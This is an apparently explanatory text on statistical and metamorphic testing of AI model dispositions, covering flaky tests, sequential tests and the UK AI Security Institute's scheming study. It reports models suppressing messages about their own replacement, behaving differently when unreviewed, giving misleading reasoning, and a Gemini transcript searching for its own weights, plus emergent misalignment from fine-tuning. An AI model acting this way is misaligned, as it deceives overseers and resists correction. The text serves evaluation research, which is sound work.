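The best argument for coverage is that low coverage is much more informative than high coverage. If no test has run a line of code, the tests cannot have revealed a fault in it. Likewise, a team that tests all 14 of Hu and colleagues' categories only in English has filled 14 of the 112 cells. It could truthfully report that it had tested every category, and readers would not know that seven languages were missing. The grid makes this visible with almost no extra work. The experiment with faulty programs also shows that gaps are worth filling, at least when the checklist comes from what the system should do rather than from how it is built.

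High coverage offers no comparable assurance. Tests reached full neuron coverage in BERT before anyone had found a failure, and practically full coverage of directions in Qwen while the test set still lacked known attacks. Once a coverage figure becomes a target, testers are also tempted to fill each empty cell with one easy test.

Coverage is therefore best used to decide where to test next. How long to keep testing a given cell depends on the upper confidence bound on its failure rate and on how bad a failure there would be. Testers often stop because they run out of time or money. They can then publish the grid with the number of tests in each cell, including the zeros, and say whether anyone also searched the outputs for behaviors not on the list.

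## Pass or fail when the same prompt gives different answers: flaky tests and repeated runs

Publishing the number of tests in each cell of a grid doesn't settle how to score a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Software teams call a test flaky if its result varies like this when nothing in the system has changed, and they mostly regard flaky tests as a nuisance.

### Flaky tests in ordinary software

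Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5 percent of test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and that almost 16 percent of tests were flaky to some degree. An average project had about 1,000 tests and needed all of them to pass before a release, so about 15 were likely to fail because of flakiness. Flaky tests were involved in 84 percent of changes from pass to fail.

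Open-source projects have the same problem. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, examined almost 4.9 million builds (automated rounds of compiling and testing) from 1,960 Java projects. Excluding reruns from an approval step, developers reran about 1 percent of the builds. In 68 percent of those, some part of the build both failed and succeeded on the same code. The most common causes were flaky tests and problems with the network or with fetching other software.

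The usual response is to run the test again. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, so that it counts as failed only after three failures in a row. Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, reruns a failed test up to five times. If the test passes once, Chromium labels it flaky and lets the build through (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*). If a test at Google is flaky too often, a tool quarantines it so that it no longer blocks anyone, and sends a developer a request to fix it. A lasting fix requires finding the cause, but Micco's colleagues were creating flaky tests about as fast as they fixed them.

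All this is based on the reasonable presumption that ordinary code usually does the same thing with the same input. If the result changes, the likely cause is something in the test setup, such as a slow server or a time limit that is too tight.

The presumption is sometimes wrong even for ordinary software. Micco warns that quarantine can hide a real bug, such as one that depends on which of two operations finishes first. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2021), based on interviews with 14 practitioners, found that teams sometimes blame a flaky test when the product itself behaves erratically. At Chromium, tests that were flaky at some point caught more than a third of the faults that new code introduced. Prediction tools that identified flaky tests with 99 percent precision would have dismissed 76 percent of those faults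 as flakiness. These figures leave out intermittent faults, because Haben and colleagues counted a fault only when every rerun failed.

### The arithmetic of retries

With a language model, an intermittent failure probably comes from the model itself rather than from a fault such as a slow server, because the model's outputs are random draws. A prompt that gives one bad answer in five runs has an elicitation probability of roughly 20 percent, which is the quantity the tester wants to measure.

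If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ runs is clean}) = 1 - p^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ runs are clean}) = (1-p)^k$$

If each run of a test fails independently with probability $p = 0.2$, the chance of a pass over three runs is 99.2 percent when one passing run is enough and 51.2 percent when all three must pass.

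| Misbehavior per run | Pass if any of 3 runs is clean | Pass if any of 6 is clean (Chromium's rule) | Pass only if all 3 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99.9999 percent | practically 100 percent | 97.0 percent |
| 20 percent | 99.2 percent | 99.99 percent | 51.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 87.5 percent | 98.4 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 27.1 percent | 46.9 percent | 0.1 percent |

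Under Chromium's rule, a model would have to misbehave about 89 percent of the time before the test had an even chance of blocking it. Quarantining flaky tests would be just as harmful, because it would remove the prompts on which the model misbehaves only some of the time.

Requiring a model to pass every run is safer but arbitrary. A model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of passing three runs but only a 37 percent chance of passing 100. The rule's strictness therefore depends on how many runs the tester's budget allows, not on how bad the behavior is.

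### What repeated runs reveal

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran a set of safety prompts 100 times each on a small model, Gemma 3N E4B, at several temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks tokens other than the most likely one. Failures made up 7.6 percent of answers at temperature 1.0, 6.8 percent at 0.7, and about 5.5 percent at zero, where the software always picks the most likely token.

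Setting the temperature to zero does not make one run sufficient. In principle, each prompt should then give the same answer every time, so 5.5 percent could mean that a few prompts always fail. But Broadwater reports, from a second experiment with four models, that some prompts switched between refusal and compliance even at fixed settings. One known cause is small rounding differences, which arise when servers process many requests together and can decide between two almost equally likely tokens. A judge that labels similar answers inconsistently would produce the same pattern, and the study does not distinguish between these two causes. Testing at temperature zero also samples a different distribution of answers from the one users get if the product runs at a higher temperature.

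In the second experiment, three runs per prompt produced no failures in 82 percent of prompt-model combinations. Models that looked similar after three runs had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two when Broadwater ran the prompts more often. Broadwater's further claim that shallow testing systematically underestimates the failure rate doesn't follow. If runs are independent, a failure rate estimated from three runs is much noisier than one estimated from 100, but no lower on average.

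The newest models have the same problem in a milder form. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when success required consistency across repeated runs and variants, and scored 100 percent when one success was enough. Across all 18 models, the gap between these last two measures ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

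The exam tests capabilities, and miscounting coffee mugs is no sign of a bad disposition. Kelly and colleagues also built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong in four tries, so models fail it more often than they fail easy questions in general. But the same answers scored 86, 97 or 100 percent depending on the scoring rule, and anyone running a propensity evaluation has to choose among the same rules.

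Even a well-measured average doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20 percent of runs on a set of 100 prompts. The first misbehaves a fifth of the time on every prompt, while the second always misbehaves on 20 prompts and never on the other 80. If a prompt passes when at least one of three runs is clean, the second model will fail 20 prompts and the first will fail, on average, less than one. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy, that models with similar averages can differ greatly in how reliably they answer the same question in different wordings. Testers should therefore publish the rate for each prompt along with the average.

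### Pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a software framework for testing AI agents, bases its verdict on the pass rate over repeated runs instead of the result of a single run. The tester sets a required pass rate, runs the scenario many times and computes a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

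Suppose the requirement is 85 percent and the agent passes 90 percent of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval goes from about 79 to 96 percent, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85 percent, so the verdict is a pass.

The third verdict is an improvement because it prevents a tester from presenting too little evidence as a good result. But the tester may be tempted to add runs after each inconclusive verdict and stop at the first pass. This gives a bad agent several chances to pass by luck, which is the same problem as rerunning a test until it passes.

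Sequential testing lets the tester check after every run without this problem. Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald invented. Say the tester wants to distinguish an agent that passes 90 percent of the time from one that passes 80 percent of the time, and accepts a 5 percent risk of failing the good agent and a 10 percent risk of passing the bad one. The procedure is as follows:

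1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After each run, add the logarithm of how much likelier the result is for the bad agent than for the good one. A clean run adds $\ln(0.8/0.9) = -0.118$, and a failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693$.
3. Stop with a pass if the score falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$, and with a fail if it rises to $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$.
4. Otherwise, run the agent again.

Twenty clean runs in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row for a fail. Each failure cancels about six clean runs. The error risks hold, to a close approximation, because the stopping limits already allow for looking after every run. From the formulas in the paper, the test takes about 54 runs on average whether the agent is the good one or the bad one, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size with the same risks. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34, but the second figure does not follow from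 the formula.)

Halving the number of runs can save a lot of money when testing agents. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time the developer changes something.

The paper reports a much larger reduction of 78 percent, from 100 runs to 22, in trials with four models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks. However, every run in those trials passed. A sequential test with no failures always stops at the same point, so the test's settings determined the figure of 22, and any flawless agent would have produced the same result. No version got worse, so the pass/fail tests had no regressions to detect, and the paper lists their detection power as zero.

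Bhardwaj also condenses each run into a "fingerprint" of features such as its length and pattern of steps, and reports that comparing fingerprints detected 86 percent of behavioral changes. But a run can change in length or number of steps without getting worse, and Bhardwaj has yet to run experiments that deliberately make an agent worse. The full system's "100 percent" saving comes from reusing recorded runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version has none to reuse.

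### Telling a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate

Developers often want to know whether a new version misbehaves more than the old one. Let the true rates be $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.02$, with $n$ independent runs of each version. The difference between the observed rates varies from one experiment to the next with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

At the usual 5 percent significance level, the tester reports a difference if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To do so in 80 percent of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that line, or 2.80 in all. Setting $p_2 - p_1 = 2.80 \times SE$ and solving for $n$ gives

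$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

for each version. The tester would expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one. If the only question is whether the new version is worse, a one-sided test brings the number down to about 1,800. With 500 runs of each, the tester would notice the doubling only about a quarter of the time.

Detecting a change in a rarer behavior takes proportionally more runs. Distinguishing a 10 percent rate from a 20 percent rate takes about 200 runs per version, whereas distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000. As with clean runs, repeating a few scenarios thousands of times supports a conclusion about those scenarios only. Giving both versions the same prompts helps, because a difference in prompts then can't be mistaken for a difference between the models.

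Checking one version against a fixed limit takes fewer runs than comparing two versions, because only one rate is uncertain. A one-sided test of whether a model's rate is 1 percent or 2 percent takes about 800 runs with the same power, and a sequential test takes between 430 and 490 on average. At these rates, one failure offsets the evidence from 68 clean runs.

### The model, the environment and the judge

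When an agent fails a test, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect, a sampling artifact or a condition in the environment, according to Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. These distinctions are useful for debugging an agent, but in tests of dispositions a defect can't be separated from a sampling artifact. If sampling leads a model to delete a user's files in one run out of 50, the same sampling will delete the files of one user in 50. The tester should therefore treat variation that comes from the model as the finding, and measure it at the settings the product will use.

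Variation from the environment is closest to ordinary flakiness. For example, a website may be down, or the provider may update the model halfway through the test. Some providers also store answers to identical prompts, so 100 runs may all return the same stored answer. Testers should remove these causes where they can, by using a fixed model version and replaying recorded tool results, and log any that remain.

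Testers should discard a run only if a fault in the test environment denied the model a fair chance to behave well or badly. If a search tool times out and the agent invents the results, the run still counts, because the model chose to invent them and users will also encounter timeouts. The rule must apply to passing runs as well as failures. Suppose a broken tool spoils 10 percent of runs at random. Discarding all the spoiled runs leaves the measured failure rate unbiased, but discarding only those that failed lowers it.

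The remaining source of variation is the judge, and its variation is pure noise. The tester can easily isolate it by having the judge label the same saved output several times, since any disagreement must come from the judge. Bhardwaj treats the agent and the judge as one random process, which keeps the statistics simple but mixes variation in the model's behavior with measurement noise.

Judge errors, whether random or consistent, also make versions harder to compare. Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of good outputs. True failure rates of 1 and 2 percent then appear as 1.79 and 2.58 percent. Because the gap is smaller and false alarms add to both rates, the tester needs about 5,400 runs per version instead of 2,300. Having a person check every flagged output would remove most of the false alarms, and at these rates that person would read only two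 or three outputs in every hundred.

### Where a threshold is still useful

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, so it eventually needs a threshold for passing or failing. That threshold should apply to the failure rate and its confidence interval, not to single runs. Huo and colleagues observe that acceptable failure thresholds in agent testing are currently set project by project, with no formal criterion. Some judgment is unavoidable, but developers can base it on how severe a failure would be and how heavily the model is used. For example, if the model could flatter the user in a million conversations a day, and the developer will accept 10,000 flattering answers a day, the limit is 1 percent. If it could delete a customer's database in a million agent tasks a day, and the developer will accept one deletion a year, the limit is about 1 in 365 million.

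All three verdicts are possible for flattery, but a pass is impossible for the deleted databases because no affordable number of clean runs could establish so low a rate. A single confirmed deletion is enough for a fail, because if the true rate were 1 in 365 million, a test of 1,000 runs would have less than a 1 in 300,000 chance of producing even one. Rerunning the test to see whether the deletion happens again would be a mistake. The deletion does need to be confirmed, since a judge with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be expected to flag one of those runs by error.

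Ordinary pass/fail tests also still suit the conventional software around a model. A permission check meant to stop an agent from deleting a database should work every time, and if it fails once in 50 runs, it has a bug.

The developer should write down the chosen limit and the rule for stopping before the first run. Otherwise, the developer could change an unwelcome verdict by adding a few more runs or raising the limit slightly.

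## Testing without a specification: metamorphic relations and the UK AI Security Institute's experiment

A limit on the failure rate is only useful if somebody can tell which outputs are failures. A pocket calculator is enough to check the online shop's outputs, but many ordinary programs have no such easy check. Software testers found ways around this problem long before anyone tested a language model.

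### The oracle problem

Testing theory usually assumes that the tester has an oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that testers often cannot get one. Suppose a program computes the sine function to 100 digits. Nobody knows the right digits without running another program of the same kind. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. A tester can easily check that every road on the route exists, but not that there is no shorter route.

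*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as something that accepts or rejects some of a system's behavior and may give no verdict on the rest. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. Where automatic oracles fall short, a person has to decide, using informal expectations and norms. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner prefers to call an oracle a tool that helps the tester decide. The tool can miss a wrong output or raise a false alarm about a correct one.

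The judge in a propensity evaluation is a fallible oracle of this kind. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that people describe what they want from a language model in terms such as "helpful" or "unbiased", which are difficult to turn into exact checks. This makes the judge's task hard.

### Checking two answers against each other

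Metamorphic testing avoids the question of whether a single output is right. It uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should, or should not, change when the tester changes the input in a known way. For the sine function, one such rule is

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$$

The tester runs the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the sine of 1.234. For instance, a program that mistook radians for degrees would return about 0.0215 for the first input and 0.0333 for the second.

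A program that returns twice the sine satisfies this relation. Another relation, $\sin^2 x + \sin^2(\pi/2 - x) = 1$, would expose the doubling, but a program that drops every minus sign satisfies both. A correct program must satisfy every such relation, but a program that satisfies them may still be wrong. In Barr and colleagues' terms, an oracle built from such relations is complete but not sound.

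Chen and colleagues wanted to derive new tests from tests that had already passed. When a program has found a route from one town to another, the tester can ask for the return route, which should be equally long. This relation holds only if the network has no one-way streets; otherwise, a difference in length does not indicate a fault. Conditions like this cause most of the difficulty in testing language models this way.

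### Relations for language tasks

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran the largest test of this kind on language tasks. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations, and implemented 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. The models answered questions about a text, decided whether one statement follows from another, rated how positive a text is, and identified how two things in a text are related. Under most of the relations, the answer should stay the same when the tester paraphrases the input, misspells a word or adds an irrelevant sentence.

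Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give a simple example in *LLMORPH*, which describes their software. The model reads that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and must say, from that sentence alone, which features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", which is correct because the sentence doesn't say. When the software added extra spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The relation alone shows that one of the answers must be wrong, but not which one.

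In the large experiment, 18 percent of 561,267 comparisons violated a relation. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand (the paper also gives the number as 967) and found that about 60 percent were real faults. The rest were false alarms, and their share ranged from 0 to 70 percent depending on the relation and the task.

False alarms most often came from alterations that changed the input too much or too little. In one case the software misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", and even a careful reader might not have understood the question. The software also made mistakes when comparing answers. It reported a violation when Charles II was described as Charles I's son in one answer and as his successor in the other, although both are correct. A relation can also suit one task but not another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" shouldn't change the answer to a question about buildings, but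 replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its rating.

The relation for the sine function is exact, so every violation is a fault. A violation in language may not be a fault, so someone has to check a sample by hand before quoting a failure rate. This still requires human judgment, but on fewer cases.

### Three candidate relations for dispositions

Some existing tests of language models come close to testing dispositions in this way. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 93 studies, and in several of them researchers changed a demographic detail in a prompt and checked whether the model treated the person differently.

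For a disposition, the tester has to compare elicitation probabilities rather than single outputs, because two runs can differ by chance. If $x$ is the original scenario, $x'$ the altered one and $p$ the elicitation probability, the relation takes one of two forms:

$$p(x') = p(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(x') \le p(x)$$

No finite number of runs can establish exact equality, so the tester must also say how large a difference would matter.

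**Conduct should not depend on whether the model believes it is watched.** Suppose one version of an email assistant's instructions says that a manager will read every message before it is sent, and another says that nobody will. The assistant should leak a trade secret no more often in the second version. This matters because people can review only a fraction of what a model does and have to infer the rest of its conduct from what they see. The relation should cover only behavior that would be wrong in either case, since some differences are legitimate. For example, if a manager will check the draft, the assistant may reasonably leave a doubtful phrase for the manager to settle. The tester also controls only what the scenario says about monitoring, and a model that thinks the whole scenario is a test may believe neither version.

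**A model should not be more likely to suppress information because it threatens the model.** In the scenario with the chief executive's messages, the tester could replace the recommendation to discontinue the AI with a recommendation to discontinue a different AI. The chief executive needs to see both messages, so the model should suppress the one about itself no more often than the other. The rates don't have to be equal, because it does no harm if the model forwards bad news about itself more often. A difference would be legitimate if one message mattered more to the company, so the tester should first ask people to rate the importance of each. The UK AI Security Institute has used a similar contrast in another evaluation, whose 297 scenarios vary, among other things, in whether the model's research would threaten its continued operation.

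**A verdict on a piece of work should not depend on who wrote it.** The tester submits the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model gives the user a more favorable verdict, that is flattery. The model may still use a kinder tone with the author and offer more advice on improving the plan. The judge therefore has to compare the verdicts and ignore the tone, which is harder than comparing two numbers.

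In each case the tester still has to assume something about right behavior, but less than a full specification would require. People who disagree about what an honest review of the business plan would say may still agree that the review shouldn't depend on who wrote the plan.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The UK AI Security Institute's study of 23 models is the fullest test of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues change one aspect of a scenario and see whether the rate of misbehavior changes. This method has the same structure as metamorphic testing, though they do not mention it. The main differences are that they measure the size of each effect instead of declaring a violation, and that some of the changes, such as an explicit instruction, ought to affect behavior.

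The experiment varied 12 factors, most of them in all 11 environments. The environments are variations on six basic scenarios, so they amount to fewer than 11 independent tests. Half of the factors are strategic, meaning they would matter to an agent that chose its actions based on their consequences.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the AI a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behavior |
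| Whether that goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date on which the scene takes place |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

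For each run, the software chose the value of every factor randomly and independently, so the factors' effects can be separated. GPT-5 judged the results and flagged 21 percent of 628,653 runs.

The researchers then fitted a logistic model. If $P$ is the probability that a given model misbehaves in a given environment, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

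Here $b$ is a baseline for that model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is what factor $i$ adds at its current value. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio. A model that misbehaves in 5 percent of runs has odds of 1 to 19. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 makes them 2 to 19, a rate of 9.5 percent, and a second such factor makes them 4 to 19, or 17 percent.

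Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 percent (an odds ratio of 5.2) is a much bigger change than a rise from 50 to 54 percent (an odds ratio of 1.2). The formula assumes that factors do not reinforce each other. The researchers made one exploratory check for such interactions and found none, but the formula would poorly describe a model that misbehaved only when three conditions coincided.

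### What changed the models' behavior

The researchers compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the formula's predictions. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the improvement, and for between 30 and 70 percent in most of the 17 models with enough data. The share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues say they don't know whether half is a lot.

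Among single factors, the largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, from a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, and from the instructions about misalignment and independence. When the two goal factors had a large effect on a model in a given environment, that effect was an increase in misbehavior 92 percent of the time. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects. Human review seldom made a large difference, and not always in the expected direction, so there is little sign that these models generally behaved worse when nobody was going to check. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything also had only a small effect. This is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences, though the scenarios may have conveyed that information too subtly.

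The date and the name of the reasoning tag should make no difference, so they serve as a check on the method. Most of their effects were tiny. One tag, "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", slightly changed the behavior of the most capable models, perhaps because they have learned to associate it with the published alignment tests in which it often appears. Irrelevant material increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's, differences that an average over all the models would have hidden.

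A single overall rate can hide large differences between environments. The judge flagged Claude Opus 4.5 in 6 percent of runs in an email-assistant environment and 14 percent in one about buying computer chips, but in no runs in the other nine. Those nine had between 182 and 503 runs each, so even if the runs were independent, the $3/n$ bound would exclude only rates above 0.6 to 1.6 percent, depending on the environment.

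The 14 percent may not be misbehavior either. In the chip scenario, a manager tells the AI to email a colleague to oppose an imminent company purchase. The judge flags any run in which the AI doesn't send the email. The Claude 4.5 models often wrote back to the manager to raise concerns and ask whether to go ahead. That could be a way to obstruct the manager by stalling until it is too late, but a conscientious human assistant might do the same. A conflict over goals had a very large effect in this scenario, and the researchers suggest this could be innocent, since asking first is more sensible when a request is more contentious. When they left out the four environments where the intended behavior was most debatable, the effects of the two goal factors shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

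Metamorphic relations did not remove the oracle problem in this experiment. The comparison between scenarios was automatic, but the rates being compared depended on a judge to identify misbehavior. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. The judge classified the refusal as misbehavior because the model had not reported the security incident in the scenario.

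### Circular analysis

The researchers had to rework their first drafts of the environments before any misbehavior appeared, in some cases trying around a dozen changes or rewriting large parts. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which the search for a behavior creates the pattern that the researcher then reports as a finding.

Suppose that a threat to the AI has no general effect on its behavior, and that misbehavior depends on accidents of wording. One in ten versions of a scenario triggers misbehavior in 10 percent of runs, and the other nine never do. A tester writes scenarios that contain a threat, discards those in which nothing happens, and finds one with a rate of 10 percent. The tester then deletes the threat as a control. The shortened text is a new version, which has a one in ten chance of triggering misbehavior, so its expected rate is 1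 percent. The threat appears to multiply the odds of misbehavior by 11, and the tester concludes that the model is disposed to preserve itself.

This mistake comes from how the tester chose the two texts. More runs would not correct it, because both rates are accurate for those texts. If the search had started from scenarios without a threat, adding a threat would have appeared to make the model safer.

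Järviniemi and colleagues tested each alteration on random combinations of factors, not only on the combination they expected to be worst, and chose the models for these trials at random. These precautions remove most of the bias, but not all. The random draws were weighted toward suspicious conditions, with a goal conflict in 75 percent of runs, so alterations that worked well with a conflict were more likely to be kept. The researchers acknowledge this and judge that it isn't a major problem. They also registered their analysis plan in advance. None of these steps shows how often the behavior would occur in scenarios that nobody had tuned to produce it.

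### What an observed failure shows

Dijkstra's principle that testing can show the presence of bugs also weakens when applied to dispositions. If the online shop overcharges a customer once, its code contains a fault, however odd the order was. A model's failure in a contrived scene proves that the behavior is possible, but not that the model tends to behave that way in situations nobody designed to produce it. Possibility alone is a weak finding, because almost any output has some probability above zero.

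Järviniemi and colleagues give two explanations for a model that resists being shut down in a test. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easy to manipulate that enough work on the scenario could have produced almost any behavior. A single rate of resistance cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a metamorphic relation can help. If the resistance depends on the shutdown threat across many scenarios that nobody tuned to produce it, self-preservation becomes more plausible.

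A low rate of interfering with shutdown is equally ambiguous. A new model that interferes less often than the old one may be less disposed to preserve itself, or less disposed to interfere with anything people have set up. The tester could separate these explanations by varying whether interfering would actually prevent the shutdown.

The UK AISI notes in a post on the study that a model might also delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. In one run, Claude Opus 4 dismissed a private message complaining that the AI was distorting the chief executive's priorities. It wrote in its reasoning that the message would reach the chief executive anyway, although its instructions explicitly said otherwise. The researchers saw similar justifications fairly often. They can't say whether the model was confused, gave a reason that wasn't its real one, or meant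 to mislead anyone reading its reasoning.

In the most dramatic transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed a report that a copy of it had tried to smuggle out its own weights, then searched the test computer for the weights and wrote a farewell statement about its values. The researchers say that such behavior is rare and that they picked the transcript because it was surprising. The transcript justifies further investigation, but it doesn't show how often a deployed model would do anything similar.

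Some tests only need to show that a failure is possible. A security tester who breaks in under artificial conditions has found a real weakness, because an attacker can recreate those conditions. The same applies to prompts that make a model help with a weapon, and Järviniemi and colleagues accept deliberate searching as a way to show that safeguards fail. A disposition can cause harm without an adversary setting up the situation, so the risk depends on how often similar situations arise. If the possible harm is irreversible, a developer may still want to restrict the model after a single contrived failure. That would be a decision about acceptable risk and wouldn't require a claim about what the model tends to do.

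### What relations miss

A model that is consistently wrong satisfies every relation that requires its behavior to stay the same. If it praises all business plans, it passes the test about authorship. In one of the institute's environments, a model has to review records of AI systems that may have cheated on their tasks, and the judge flags it if it recommends deployment despite the cheating. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. With a rate of 99.8 percent, neither a threat nor a promise of human review could make it noticeably worse. (Many models failed this test because they hadn't read all the records, which is carelessness or lack of ability rather than scheming.)

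Cho and colleagues' data give an idea of how often this happens, because they used questions with known answers. The original answer was wrong in about 37 percent of comparisons, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation held anyway, usually because the altered question drew a similar wrong answer. Their software wrongly marked some acceptable answers as errors, which could have inflated that proportion. But the proportion was even higher, about four fifths, in the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, where the single-word answers are easy to compare. In 11 percent of all comparisons, the relation failed although the original answer was right. Testing the original question alone would have missed any fault that the alteration exposed.

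A metamorphic test can also miss differences in rare behavior. If a model suppresses a message about itself once in 10,000 runs and a message about another AI once in a million, a test with 500 runs of each will most likely record no suppressions for either. The relation appears to hold, although the true rates differ by a factor of 100.

Testers should therefore combine relations with some cases where the right answer is undisputed, such as a business plan with an obvious arithmetical error. They should also publish both rates, not just the difference. A developer could train a model to satisfy the relation alone by making it suppress the other AI's bad news as often as its own.

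## Whether misbehavior comes as separate, countable defects: the case of emergent misalignment

When a test exposes a failure in ordinary software, someone records it in a bug tracker, and the entry stays open until a programmer has changed the code and the failure no longer occurs. People who follow this routine assume that a fault has a location, that a repair removes it without affecting the rest of the program, and that testers can count faults. These assumptions sometimes fail for ordinary software, because a poor overall design can cause problems throughout a program and a careless repair can add new faults. The "more than 100" faults in the online shop fit all of the assumptions.

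Estimates of how many faults remain depend on the count. Butler and Finelli's falling failure rate, for instance, only makes sense if each repair removes a fault. Another method, which ecologists use to count fish, has two testers search independently. If they find $a$ and $b$ faults, and $c$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

because the share of the second tester's faults that the first tester also found indicates what share of all faults the first tester found. If they find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, the total is about 30. They have found 25 of them, so five remain. But suppose the reports concern a language model, and a stricter reader thinks that only three of them match. The estimate becomes 100 faults, with 68 still to find.

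When programmers disagree about whether two failures come from the same fault, they can usually settle it by fixing the code. If one small change stops both failures, they came from the same fault. It is much less clear how to settle this for a language model.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model gave misaligned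 answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a preregistered set of 48.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misbehavior in the original tests. Since the second control used the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns something about the kind of assistant that would write such code without being asked. But in Nadaf's own runs with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, the teaching version produced at least as much misbehavior as the original.

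Testers could file the fine-tuned GPT-4o's misbehavior as one bug or as several dozen. An obvious way to decide is to look for a common cause inside the model.

### A shared cause, up to a point

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI identified a possible internal cause of emergent misalignment. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and artificially turned them up or down. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.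 The rise in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones.

They propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, part of the cause is ordinary fiction that the model was trained on before it saw the insecure code.

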